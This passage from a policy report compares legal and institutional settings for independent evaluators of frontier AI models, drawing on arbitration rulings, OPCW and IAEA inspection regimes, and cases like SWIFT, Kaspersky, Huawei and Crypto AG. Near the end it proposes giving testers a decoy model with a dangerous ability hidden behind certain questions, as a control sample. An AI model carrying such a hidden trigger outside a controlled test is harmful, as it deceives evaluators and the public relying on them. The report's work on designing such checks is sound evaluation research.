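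A Russian law of June 2020, known as the Lugovoy Law, lets Russian courts take over disputes involving sanctions or sanctioned parties, whatever the contract provides, and order the other side to stop arbitrating abroad.

The German arm of the Italian bank UniCredit guaranteed part of an advance payment that a Russian company, RusChemAlliance, made for gas-processing plants. The guarantees provided for arbitration in Paris. After the builders stopped work because of EU sanctions, RusChemAlliance demanded payment under the guarantees. UniCredit refused, and in August 2023 RusChemAlliance sued in St Petersburg for €443 million. French courts do not issue orders forbidding a party to sue abroad, so UniCredit went to the English courts, which could act because English law governed the guarantees. The UK Supreme Court (2024) upheld an injunction ordering RusChemAlliance to drop its Russian case.

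RusChemAlliance could ignore the injunction because it had no assets outside Russia, but UniCredit had a great deal to lose inside the country. In December 2024 the St Petersburg court ordered UniCredit to take every step it could to cancel the English order or face a €250 million penalty. UniCredit complied, and in February 2025 the English Court of Appeal lifted the injunction at the bank's request. A bank in the same position today might not obtain an injunction at all, because under the new English rule the law of the seat, in this case French law, would normally govern the arbitration clause.

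A seat in Asia did not protect Linde, the German builder in the same project, from a Russian judgment. Linde began an arbitration in Hong Kong, and a court there forbade the Russian proceedings, but the St Petersburg court ruled against Linde anyway. RusChemAlliance then tried to enforce the judgment in Kazakhstan, which Russia does not class as unfriendly, and the Kazakh courts refused. The judgment could therefore be enforced mainly against Linde's assets in Russia.

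Russian courts applied the law in 392 of the 480 cases in which they considered it, according to a count that NYU Law cites, and they assessed only once whether the Russian party actually lacked access to justice. In April 2025 Russia's Constitutional Court called for case-by-case assessment, but Akin cites reports of more than 250 injunctions that year, more than in 2024. The Russian Supreme Court widened the law's reach in June 2026. Kulkov and Ivanova (2026) explain in *Russian Supreme Court publishes review of court cases on sanctions-related disputes* that a connection with sanctions may now be enough for the law to apply, even if the Russian party could get a fair hearing abroad. The court also presumed that arbitrators from states Russia lists as "unfriendly", including Switzerland and Singapore, lack impartiality.

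Russian courts don't always intervene. SCC Online's *Russian Arbitrazh Court Refuses to Halt LCIA Arbitration Proceedings* reports that one refused to halt a London-administered arbitration. The EU and Switzerland have also forbidden their courts to recognise injunctions under the Lugovoy Law, so companies with nothing in Russia can usually continue an arbitration.

Switzerland has a reputation for neutrality, but it has adopted sanctions against Russia, and its courts apply them to awards made elsewhere. In a decision reported in April 2026, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court refused to enforce an award from a non-Russian arbitration in favour of an Angolan company. A sanctioned Russian entity owned 41 per cent of the company, and several of its directors had what NYU Law quotes as "Russian sounding names".

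### Two rulings on sports arbitration in Lausanne

The most prominent arbitration body in Switzerland is the Court of Arbitration for Sport in Lausanne, which hears disputes between athletes or clubs and the organisations that run their sports. Because its seat is in Switzerland, only the Swiss Federal Supreme Court can annul its awards. In the summer of 2025, two European courts found that this review was not always enough.

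Caster Semenya, a South African middle-distance runner, challenged rules that required her to lower her natural testosterone to compete in women's events. The arbitrators rejected her claim despite serious concerns about the rules, and in 2020 the Swiss court dismissed her appeal because it did not consider the award incompatible with public policy. On 10 July 2025, the European Court of Human Rights held by 15 votes to 2 that Switzerland had violated her right to a fair hearing, according to its *Violation of international athlete’s right to a fair hearing* (2025). It found that the Swiss court should have examined her case with particular rigour because World Athletics had imposed arbitration on her and the dispute concerned fundamental rights.

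The judges ruled by 13 votes to 4 that her other complaints, including one about discrimination, were inadmissible because they fell outside Switzerland's jurisdiction. Apart from the legal proceedings, nothing connected her or the rules with Switzerland. But her appeal to the Swiss court was enough to make Switzerland responsible for the quality of that court's review.

The second case began when the Belgian football club RFC Seraing sold shares in the future income from four players to a Maltese company. FIFA, football's world governing body, forbids such deals, so it fined the club 150,000 Swiss francs and barred it from registering players for four transfer periods. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Royal Football Club Seraing* (2025), the arbitrators in Lausanne cut the ban to three periods but rejected the club's argument that FIFA's rule broke EU law. The Swiss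 court dismissed the club's challenge to the award in 2018, partly because it doesn't count competition rules as public policy. The club had also been challenging the rule in the Belgian courts since 2015, and in December 2019 the Brussels appeal court treated the award as final.

On 1 August 2025, the EU's Court of Justice disagreed, ruling in *Football* (2025) that courts in member states must be able to review such awards in depth for compliance with EU public policy, and to grant temporary relief in the meantime. Those courts must disregard any national law or sporting rule that prevents this. The judges again relied on the fact that the sports body had imposed arbitration on the club, so the ruling poses less of a threat to contracts like the one between the mining company and the shipyard. Critics still worry that it makes awards less final. *Res judicata and “Effective Judicial Review”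 in (Sports) Arbitration*, on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, argues that it invites courts to interfere outside the usual procedures for annulling or enforcing awards.

### Comparing arbitration with AI evaluation

Evaluators need much the same from local courts as arbitrators do. A judge should be able to order a developer to preserve its logs, should hold both sides to their contract, and should otherwise stay out of the work. A country with a good record in arbitration probably has predictable commercial judges, which counts in its favour as a host. But its arbitration law won't cover the evaluation. That law gives judges specific ways to support a tribunal and limits their reasons for overturning its award, whereas a dispute about an evaluator's report would fall under ordinary rules on contracts, secrets and defamation.

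Arbitrators also need less cooperation than evaluators do. They usually decide a single past dispute on the evidence the two sides bring. If one side stays away, they can proceed without it, and if it withholds a document, they can infer that the document would have hurt its case. An evaluator has to keep investigating as the developer changes the model, and can't continue if the developer cuts off access. A contract could let the evaluator draw a similar inference and publish it, which would go further than METR's disclosure of what Anthropic had redacted. That might embarrass a developer into cooperating, but it would not show whether the model could help make a pathogen.

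The way parties appoint arbitrators may be more useful to copy than their choice of city. Suppose an American developer wanted to satisfy a Chinese ministry. The developer and the ministry could each name one expert, and those two could choose a third to lead the work. Both would then have some control over who did the evaluation, whereas the ministry has none when the developer hires the evaluator. Both governments would still have to give permission, since the American one could refuse to let the ministry's expert see the model.

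No equivalent of the New York Convention covers an evaluator's findings. A finding that a model is dangerous doesn't decide a dispute between two parties, so it isn't an award, and no court has to act on it. Calling the evaluator an arbitrator would not change this. Governments that wanted to rely on one another's evaluations would need a separate agreement to recognize them.

The Convention could still help with disputes about the evaluation contract. If a developer broke a promise of access, arbitrators in Geneva could award damages, and the evaluator could enforce the award wherever the developer had assets. They might also order the developer to restore access, but an American court would probably refuse to enforce the order if it required breaking US export law. The UniCredit case suggests that an evaluator with money in San Francisco would also have to obey an American court, whatever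 a Swiss tribunal had decided.

The largest difference between arbitration and model evaluation is who has to accept the result. The mining company and the shipyard can keep their award confidential because only they need to accept it, but an evaluation is meant to inform people who had no part in the contract. People who work in arbitration already find this difficult in disputes that raise matters of public interest, where 47 per cent of respondents to Queen Mary's survey saw balancing confidentiality and transparency as a major challenge and 46 per cent cited arbitrators' lack of power over third parties. Most wanted to keep commercial cases confidential, although support for publishing redacted awards was greater when a state was involved.

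A hospital that uses an AI model, or a government whose website a model might attack, is therefore in a position more like Semenya's than the shipyard's, because the result affects it even though it didn't choose the evaluator, the contract or the country. The 2025 rulings don't apply to AI evaluations, but their reasoning suggests what outsiders might reasonably ask for. The EU court required that a court from the legal system whose rules were at stake be able to examine the award in depth, but it did not object to the seat in Lausanne. For AI, the equivalent would be letting a sceptical government's own experts inspect the evaluator's evidence, which a developer could allow whether the evaluator worked in Geneva or Berkeley.

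## How treaty inspectors and technology companies have used neutral countries

Governments that distrust one another already let outside experts inspect evidence on their territory. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that countries have destroyed their chemical weapons and are not making new ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. Technology companies have no such treaties to rely on, but several have moved data or testing abroad to reassure suspicious customers, with much more mixed results.

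### Immunity in The Hague and Vienna

The International Atomic Energy Agency is based in Austria, which has been permanently neutral since 1955. Russia, China and Iran are members, and they also joined the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons even though its host, the Netherlands, is a founding member of NATO. Each host government gave up much of its power over the organisation in a headquarters agreement, a treaty that grants immunities such as protection for premises and archives.

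The OPCW (1997) approved its agreement with the Dutch government in May of that year, and it took effect on 7 June, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement between the Kingdom of the Netherlands and the OPCW* (1997). Its main protections would interest any evaluator:

- Dutch officials may not enter the headquarters without the director-general's permission, even if another law authorises them to. Fire safety is the main exception.
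- The archives, which include computer data, and the chemical samples are "inviolable", wherever they are and whoever holds them.
- Nobody can sue the OPCW over its official work, apart from certain claims for vehicle accidents, injuries and deaths.
- The OPCW can make internal rules that override Dutch law inside the building. If the two sides disagree about a rule, it applies until they settle the dispute.
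- The OPCW may publish freely and send messages in code. The Dutch government must admit its staff and experts whatever their nationality, and can't apply its own import and export bans to the organisation's official goods.

*The Texts of the Agency's Agreements with the Republic of Austria* (IAEA, 1959) contains similar terms, in force since March 1958. It also forbids Austria to intercept the agency's official communications. The agency may run its own laboratories, but it must agree on safeguards with the Austrian authorities for any that could endanger health or property.

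American prosecutors who wanted the OPCW's files after an incident could not get them by asking Dutch police to search the building, because the police could not lawfully enter. *Los privilegios e inmunidades* (2015), a legal article, found that the OPCW had protected its immunities adequately with almost no legal conflicts.

An evaluator can't obtain this status just by registering in The Hague. Governments would have to create an international organisation for it or attach it to an existing one. The Netherlands set a precedent for AI bodies when it made a host agreement with the United Nations for a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in The Hague, the text of which is reproduced by Lawreader. That centre belongs to a UN crime and justice research institute and does not test frontier models as its main work, but a testing centre could use the same legal form.

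If the evaluator had legal immunity, a developer harmed by a careless report could not sue it for defamation, and a hospital that relied on a wrong result could not sue it either. The evaluator would need its own complaints procedure, which critics would have to trust.

Headquarters agreements also bind only the host. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires other OPCW members to grant the organization the immunities it needs for its work, but governments don't always give international officials that much protection. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that the United States had listened to dozens of phone calls between Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, and Iranian diplomats, and was searching them for material that might help remove him. Austria, the agency's host, had promised not to intercept its calls, but that promise did not bind other countries.

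Member states can also put pressure on an organisation from within. In 2002 the United States campaigned to dismiss the OPCW's first director-general, José Bustani, whom it accused of mismanagement. Bustani believed the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Convention. Members voted him out by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get the job back. An international AI evaluator would face the same risk if one government supplied much of its budget and nearly all of the models.

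### Inspection without redaction

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives OPCW inspectors rights that no outside evaluator of an AI company has. After the OPCW announces a routine inspection, the government concerned must admit the team and, as necessary, help it reach the site within 12 hours of arrival. The inspectors choose what to examine and can see the records they consider relevant.

In return, the inspected country can protect itself. Its representatives may watch all the team's work, attend staff interviews and object to questions they consider irrelevant. If the team leader insists, the question goes to them in writing, and the inspectors can record any refusal in their report. The country also receives copies of the information gathered and may keep a portion of every sample. A chemical plant engineer who knows of a hidden store has little reason to mention it in an interview with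 an official present. METR's conditions are stricter because they require private interviews.

The inspection rules differ most from the AI contracts of 2026 in how they handle reports. Inspectors must write a factual report within ten days and send it to the inspected country, which can add written comments but can't delete anything. The report then goes to the director-general and stays confidential. If it suggests a breach, the director-general informs the Executive Council, a committee of member states.

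A developer and its evaluators could copy this arrangement. If OPCW rules had applied, a small group of governments would have received the full text of METR's November report, along with Anthropic's objections. The public would still have had less information than it wanted, but a foreign ministry could have judged the redacted evidence for itself. Anthropic would presumably object that the governments might leak or use its methods, much as chemical companies did when governments were negotiating the Convention.

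Neither organisation can force a country to admit its inspectors. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors, and in July 2025, after Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites, it suspended cooperation and the remaining inspectors left. The agency's archives in Vienna were as safe as before, but its inspectors could no longer check what was happening in Iran.

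### Laboratories in rival countries

At least two laboratories must analyse any chemical samples that inspectors send away for testing. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 approved laboratories in 24 countries. Russia, China and the United States have two each, and Iran, Britain, Switzerland and Singapore have one each. Many belong to their countries' armed forces. The OPCW therefore approves laboratories in countries that are likely to watch one another, instead of looking for neutral ones.

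To qualify, a laboratory needs accreditation under an international quality standard and at least two As and a B in three consecutive OPCW tests. It then normally has to take a test every year. In the latest round, described in OPCW (2026), a South Korean laboratory helped prepare the samples and a Spanish one helped evaluate the answers, so neither took part as an ordinary candidate. Twenty-five countries had nominated 32 laboratories, including those two.

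The organisation publishes the grades. Both Russian laboratories got an A in each of the three tests they have taken since 2023, while laboratories in India, Japan, Poland and Romania have had a C or a D over the same period. Four of the 29 laboratories are suspended, and a laboratory that fails can't receive real samples until it recovers. Laboratories in countries friendly to the host state thus get no allowance for poor work, and the published grades make it harder to dismiss a Russian or American laboratory as incompetent.

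The procedure had its best-known test after 4 March 2018, when a nerve agent poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal, his daughter and a policeman in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia and asked the OPCW for help. The OPCW says its team collected blood and environmental samples without involving the British investigators and sent them to four laboratories. The results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. After another poisoning in nearby Amesbury that June, two laboratories found the same substance.

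Each batch can also contain a control sample, whose contents the OPCW keeps from the laboratories. If a laboratory misses the chemical in the control or reports one that isn't there, its other results are unreliable. The control in the Salisbury batch led to a dispute. On 14 April the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, citing confidential results from Switzerland's Spiez Laboratory, said that the samples contained BZ, an incapacitating agent, and its precursors. He asked why the OPCW had left this finding out of its report. TASS, the Russian state news agency, also reported his claim that NATO countries had such weapons in service.

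Four days later the OPCW's director-general, Ahmet Üzümcü, told the Executive Council that a BZ precursor had been in the control sample and had nothing to do with Salisbury, as the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. The laboratories had found and reported it, as they were supposed to. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) quotes his assurance that they identified no other chemical.

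Spiez could not defend itself. Its spokesman told TASS that it was contractually bound to secrecy and that the OPCW had refused to name the laboratories involved. The OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* explains that this secrecy protects the laboratories' independence. It presumably makes them harder to bribe, threaten or hack. But for four days it also left a false impression that only the OPCW could correct. An AI evaluator bound by a strict confidentiality clause could be in the same position if a developer or a minister misquoted its report. Its contract should let it correct public misstatements of its findings.

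It is hard to say how many people the four laboratories persuaded. Russia did not accept Britain's account, and more than 20 countries had already expelled Russian diplomats in March, before the results arrived. But without the procedure, Russia could have argued that Britain's military laboratory had found what its government wanted. Instead, Lavrov had to rely on a claim about one laboratory's results, which the OPCW could check and answer.

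The chemistry was also a narrow question, and the OPCW did not say who had brought the nerve agent to Salisbury. Its experts faced a much harder question after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, when they had to judge how gas cylinders had ended up on and inside two buildings. An OPCW engineer's dissenting analysis leaked in 2019. Russia used it to attack the final report, and the organisation investigated the leak. Extra laboratories could not settle that argument, because it was about how to interpret the scene. METR's forecast that nothing would soon slow Anthropic's research is also an interpretation, so two evaluators with the same data might reasonably disagree about it.

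### The Russian operation of April 2018

While the Salisbury samples were still in the news, the Dutch government had to protect the OPCW, which it hosts, from spies. The Dutch military intelligence chief, General Onno Eichelsheim, described the operation in the Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*. Four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, landed in Amsterdam on 10 April with diplomatic passports and rented a car. The Dutch noticed them the next day, partly through information from a foreign partner. On 13 April the officers parked at a hotel beside the OPCW, with the back of the car towards its offices. The boot contained an antenna, under a jacket, for breaking into the organisation's wifi and collecting passwords.

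Dutch officers intervened at 4:45 that afternoon and sent the four men home the same day. The men left equipment behind, and one had a taxi receipt from a street behind a GRU barracks in Moscow. They also had train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April, and one laptop contained searches about the Spiez laboratory. Switzerland's intelligence service told The Moscow Times (2018) that it had worked with the Dutch and the British and had helped prevent illegal actions against critical Swiss infrastructure.

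The Netherlands met its legal duty under the headquarters agreement to protect the building, but it relied on allies to do so. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* credits British help, and a neutral host with weaker intelligence ties might not have heard about the four Russian officers in time. Those same ties could worry anyone who fears spying by the host's allies, since it is much less certain that the Dutch would have publicly expelled British or American officers as they did the Russians.

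Meeting in neutral Switzerland had not protected anti-doping officials two years earlier. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking* alleges that two of the same men travelled to Lausanne in September 2016, during an anti-doping conference. They allegedly broke into a hotel's wifi, got a Canadian official's login details, and let colleagues use them to enter his organisation's network in Canada. Prosecutors have not had to prove this in court, but the Dutch found logs on one officer's laptop showing that he had been in Lausanne that month.

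An evaluator with unreleased findings about a frontier model would be as attractive a target as an anti-doping official, and its staff would also travel. The OPCW operation is a reason to ask a possible host country which agency would detect an attempted break-in, and whether that agency has any duty to warn a small private association.

### SWIFT's data centre in Switzerland

US Treasury subpoenas led SWIFT, the Belgian bank-messaging cooperative, to reorganise its data storage. SWIFT used to keep a copy of every message for 124 days at both of its data centres, in the Netherlands and Virginia, so even a payment from Madrid to Milan left a copy in the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, the Treasury began demanding messages from the Virginia centre for investigations into terrorist financing. The New York Times revealed the programme in June 2006, and European data-protection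 authorities concluded that SWIFT had broken European law.

In 2007 SWIFT announced that it would open a third data centre, in Switzerland, and divide its traffic into zones. From January 2010, it stored messages between European banks only in the Netherlands and Switzerland, so the United States could no longer get them by subpoenaing SWIFT's centre in Virginia.

The United States negotiated with the EU instead. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010, by 378 votes to 196, because members thought it protected privacy too weakly. A second took effect that August. The Treasury must now send each request to Europol, the EU's police agency, which checks whether it is as narrow as possible. SWIFT can then hand over data in bulk. American analysts may search the data for a person only if they already have evidence linking that person to terrorism, and monitors, including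 one appointed by the EU, can block a search.

The United States regained most of its access within eight months, but on worse terms. A foreign parliament had voted on those terms, and outsiders could see some of the searches. Under the new checks, Europol had approved every American request, but its data-protection supervisors reported in 2011 that the requests were too vague to assess properly.

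The Swiss site played a smaller part in this than the company's new zones did. SWIFT could have kept the European copies in Belgium with nearly the same legal effect, since the important change was moving them out of the United States. It also remained a Belgian company, so it complied when the EU ordered it to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012, regardless of where its servers were. In November 2018 it suspended some Iranian banks again after the United States restored its own sanctions, which the EU opposed. American officials had warned that SWIFT could face penalties if it didn't cut the banks off. An evaluator that kept its notes in Switzerland but depended on American models, staff and donors would be open to the same pressure.

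### Kaspersky's move to Zurich

The Moscow antivirus company Kaspersky hoped to use Switzerland to ease distrust of it as a Russian company. Antivirus software can read almost any file on a computer, and it regularly uploads suspicious files for analysis. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products, saying that Russian intelligence could force the company to help. Congress soon wrote the ban into law.

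Kaspersky responded with its Global Transparency Initiative. In November 2018 it began processing European customers' suspicious files in Zurich, and two years later it said it had also moved this work there for customers in North America and several Asia-Pacific countries. It opened a centre in Zurich where governments and business customers could inspect its source code and updates. Outside firms audited and certified parts of its systems.

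None of this satisfied the American government. In June 2024 the Commerce Department prohibited Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States, and from September the company could not supply updates to existing American customers. The department concluded that no safeguard short of a ban would be enough because Kaspersky was still subject to Russian jurisdiction. Germany's cybersecurity agency had made a similar argument in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, when it advised German users to replace the software because a Russian company could be forced to attack systems against its will.

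The objection was mainly that the company's owners, managers and most of its programmers were still in Russia, and those programmers could send a harmful update through a server in Zurich as easily as through one in Moscow. The location of the uploaded files had little bearing on this. The inspections didn't remove the worry either, since a customer who read the source code couldn't know what a later update would contain.

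Perhaps no arrangement would have worked. The American decision came during a war, and relations with Russia might have led to a ban even if Kaspersky had moved all its staff. But Kaspersky had moved the part of its business that was easiest to move, and an evaluator might be tempted to do the same. An association with an address in Zurich and a server in a Swiss bunker, but with its staff, director and funders in San Francisco, would give a Chinese reader the same reason for doubt.

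### Huawei's testers in Banbury

The Chinese equipment maker Huawei accepted inspection in the customer's own country. British telephone companies had bought its equipment since 2005, and the British government worried that China might use the equipment for spying or sabotage. In 2010 Huawei opened a testing centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire. Huawei owned and funded the centre, but its staff needed British security clearance and worked with the intelligence agency GCHQ.

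Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee complained in 2013 that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government then set up an oversight board, chaired by a senior British cybersecurity official. The board published a report every year and commissioned an annual audit of the centre's independence from Huawei's headquarters.

The reports became steadily more critical. In 2018 the board could give only limited assurance that it could manage the risks to national security. In 2019 it found no material progress on the problems it had raised. In one product, the testers found 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library whose old versions often have known security holes. They also struggled to confirm that the source code Huawei gave them produced the software running in British networks. Without that confirmation, they could learn little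 about the equipment by reviewing the code.

The board harshly criticized the defects but attributed them to poor engineering. It did not blame the Chinese state, because it had no evidence for that accusation. Huawei promised to spend $2 billion on improvements. The board's findings are among the best evidence in any of these cases that inspectors can be honest about a company that pays them.

Good inspection did not settle whether Britain would use Huawei's equipment. In January 2020 the government limited Huawei to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of new networks. In May the United States restricted foreign chipmakers' use of American technology to make chips for Huawei. British officials concluded that Huawei would have to redesign its products with unfamiliar parts, and that they could no longer be confident of managing the risk. In July the government banned companies from buying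 new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027. The board had reported faults, but the American export rule prompted the final decision, and American pressure and opposition from the governing party's own members of parliament also played a part.

### TikTok's European data

TikTok, whose parent company ByteDance is Chinese, set up a similar arrangement for personal data. In March 2023 it announced Project Clover, under which it promised to store European users' data in Ireland and Norway and to restrict employees' access to it from other regions. It hired NCC Group, a British security company, to monitor the flow of data and check the controls.

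Controlling where data was stored was again easier than controlling remote access to it. In May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission, TikTok's main privacy regulator in the EU, fined it €530 million, mostly because staff in China could open European users' data remotely and TikTok had not shown that the data had equivalent protection there. TikTok said that the decision mainly concerned the period before Clover and that it would appeal. Throughout the inquiry, TikTok had told the regulator that it did not store European data on servers in China, but in April 2025 it disclosed that it had discovered in February that some had been stored there.

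The regulator had relied on TikTok's statement about its own systems. The episode shows that an outside monitor can do good work within its contract while something important happens outside it. It doesn't prove that NCC Group failed, since its task was to monitor particular controls and TikTok itself found the error. OpenAI's evaluators have a similar limitation because they see only selected models and records. Unlike NCC Group, the Irish commission could demand answers from TikTok and fine it, because TikTok wanted to keep its European users.

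### A Swiss company that belonged to the CIA

Crypto AG, in the Swiss canton of Zug, sold machines that encrypted diplomatic and military messages. More than 100 governments bought them over the decades, including Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan. The machines appealed to buyers partly because the seller came from a neutral country with no obvious reason to spy on its customers.

In February 2020 the Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF, citing an internal CIA history, reported that the CIA and the West German intelligence service had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970. A law firm in Liechtenstein hid their ownership. The two services had the machines' encryption weakened so that they could read many customers' messages. The German service sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.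 Most employees did not know about the arrangement. Iran imprisoned one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, for nine months in 1992 on suspicion of espionage, and he did not know why his interrogators doubted the machines.

In a November 2020 report, the Swiss parliament's oversight committee for the intelligence services found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services owned Crypto AG and that the company exported weakened machines. The Swiss service later used this knowledge to read foreign messages. The committee considered its cooperation with the Americans lawful, but criticised the service for not telling the government, which learned of it only in late 2019. The committee also concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for the company's actions.

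For evaluators, the most troubling part of the Crypto AG case is Switzerland's own conduct. Bühler's accusations led the Swiss federal police to investigate the company in the 1990s. They found no proof, although another part of the Swiss state already knew the accusations were true. If a foreign ministry had asked Bern for reassurance, Swiss officials would probably have given it in good faith.

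The Soviet Union and China never bought Crypto AG's machines, apparently because they suspected the company had Western ties despite its Swiss address. The customers who relied most on Swiss neutrality were therefore the ones whose messages the CIA could read. Those customers also had no practical way to examine the machines' encryption, whereas modern cryptographers expect designers to publish their methods so that outsiders can search for weaknesses. A company in a similar position today would do well to ask for proof of who ultimately owns and funds an evaluator.

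### What made the results believable

The table lists what the party under suspicion still controlled under each arrangement. That control explains the outcomes better than the choice of country does.

| Case | Where the work happened | What outsiders could check | What the suspected party still controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW samples | Several laboratories in different countries | Laboratories' test grades; results from at least two laboratories | Entry to its territory |
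| SWIFT | The Netherlands and Switzerland, then a negotiated transfer | Some American searches, through Europol and appointed monitors | The US Treasury still chose what to request |
| Kaspersky | Zurich | Source code, by appointment; audits of some systems | Programmers, managers and future updates in Russia |
| Huawei | Banbury | Annual public reports from a British-led board | The engineering process in China |
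| TikTok | Ireland and Norway | Data flows, through a paid monitor; an EU regulator's inquiry | Staff access and its own account of where data went |
| Crypto AG | Zug | Almost nothing | Everything that mattered, including who owned the company |

Of these examples, only the OPCW has a safeguard against a dishonest inspector as well as a dishonest host. If the Swiss laboratory had secretly worked for one side, as Crypto AG did, another laboratory's results would probably have exposed it. A single evaluator can't offer that protection, wherever it is based, and two evaluators offer less of it if they share funders or an office.

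Immunity protected the OPCW's files from its host government and obliged Dutch police to defend the building, but it did not make the results more accurate. Readers believed the chemistry because of the laboratories' grades and the control sample. If a treaty body had immunity but published no methods, outsiders would have to trust its results without being able to check them, much as Crypto AG's customers trusted its machines.

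Publishing details also helped the Huawei oversight board, even though its testers worked for Huawei, because anyone who knew about software could understand why 70 copies of a library were a bad sign.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Parts of the OPCW's procedure would transfer well to AI evaluation. Suppose several governments wanted to know whether a model gave useful help with making a nerve agent. An international body could choose three institutes, say in Britain, Singapore and China, and give each remote access to the same version of the model. It could also give them a second model in which its own staff had hidden a dangerous ability that appeared only in response to certain questions. The institutes would not be told which model was which. If an institute missed the hidden ability, its tests would be too weak to clear the real model. If the three disagreed about the real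 model, the body could ask them to compare transcripts before any government saw a result.

This would be the equivalent of a control sample. It would need a body that both the institutes and the developer trusted to prepare the second model and choose the participants, but it wouldn't need a neutral country.

A laboratory can't do much harm with a trace of nerve agent on a piece of cloth, and it returns or destroys whatever remains, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights has the model itself. The OPCW can therefore send samples to Russia and China, while an American developer would refuse to send its weights there and its government would forbid it. Remote access would avoid sending the weights, but the three institutes would have to trust that they were all querying the same model. Huawei's testers had years to work on this problem with source code.

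Chemicals also stay the same, so the 2018 Salisbury result still holds, whereas a developer can change a model or its filters within weeks of a test. Chemists agree on what identifies a substance. They compare its signature with a reference, so laboratories in Tehran and California can use the same method and expect the same answer. Evaluators have no comparable reference for deceptive behaviour, and results can change with the wording of a question.

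In the Chemical Weapons Convention, 193 countries have promised to admit inspectors. Without that promise, the treaty organization's offices in The Hague would have little information for their immunity to protect. AI developers have signed contracts with evaluators, but no government has agreed to let foreign inspectors examine a company's models on its territory. A neutral country could sign a headquarters agreement with an AI evaluator before any government agrees to inspections, but the evaluator's protected archives would then hold only what developers and their governments had chosen to send.

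## Comparing the countries that could host evaluators

An evaluator of frontier models could realistically work from the United States, the United Kingdom, an EU member state, Switzerland or Singapore, or from an international organisation with its own immunities. These hosts differ in access to models, protection of records, freedom to publish, which readers will accept the findings, staff, computing power and cost. For a private evaluator with about 30 employees who test closed American models, no host is best on all seven, and the hosts with the easiest access to models tend to be the ones that distant readers trust least.

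### Fathom's study of national readiness

The closest thing to a published method for comparing countries is *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private verifiers. It draws on more than 50 interviews with policy leaders, regulators, civil society and industry figures in Australia, Brussels, Canada, France, Singapore and the UK. Fathom concluded that readiness for independent verification follows a pattern regular enough to assess across countries. It also argues that independent evaluation is far more valuable when different countries' systems can work together.

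Fathom takes no donations from companies, including AI developers, so it has no obvious financial reason to prefer a particular answer. But it has spent years arguing for independent verification organisations in the United States and wants the idea to spread. A study of how ready countries are for this model assumes that they should adopt it. Britain tests models through a state institute, and the EU has a regulator that can appoint its own experts. Either might fall short of Fathom's standard yet have more experience or legal power than a country with a tidy licensing law.

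The study also rests on only fifty interviews across six places. Eight or nine in each is enough to collect informed opinions but not to measure anything. Fathom commissioned the interviews early in 2026, before the June export order made clear how quickly foreigners could lose access to American models. All six places are allies or close partners of the United States, so the interviews don't show whom a Chinese ministry would trust. And a country ready to oversee the AI its own citizens use may still be a poor host for evaluators who test models for foreign governments.

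### The United States

Evaluators in the United States have the best access to American models. Both the June order and the release of Mythos 5.1 favoured American organisations over foreign ones, and an American nonprofit with American staff faces little risk from export rules. It is also close to the developers' offices, where the deepest audits happen.

Most of the people and computers an evaluator in the United States would need belong to the industry. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, reported that the private sector holds nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and that almost 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into it. She doubted that government review would be any more independent, because intelligence officials would staff it and the companies would influence it. By July the government had more say over which models came out, but Netzwoche's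 *USA prüfen KI-Spitzenmodelle nach unklaren Kriterien* (2026) reported that it was largely unclear what criteria applied and who would decide on restrictions. Private evaluators don't have to take part in that process, but developers that have to satisfy officials may have less time for them.

American law protects publication better than the law of any other country considered here, as long as the evaluator hasn't signed the right away. But it gives records little protection, because prosecutors and private litigants can demand them directly. The main weakness is that foreign readers may not trust the findings. They know that the White House asked developers in September to keep new models from British testers, and they may wonder what it has asked American testers to leave out of their reports.

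### The United Kingdom

Britain has one of the oldest government testing programmes. It grew out of the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where governments and AI companies agreed to test new models together before and after release, according to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. The governments also intended to share results with other countries where relevant.

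The UK AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 frontier models, according to a commentary from the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. In 2026 it was the only non-American body that Anthropic allowed to judge the safety of the first Mythos model, and it published its evaluation within a week. The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect. The commentary concludes that London is the best place for such reviews, but Marta Granados Hernández, who wrote it, is not disinterested, because she is a Google public policy fellow and the institute tests Google's models. The fixes to GPT-5 are good evidence that the tests were useful, though nobody knows how many weaknesses the institute missed.

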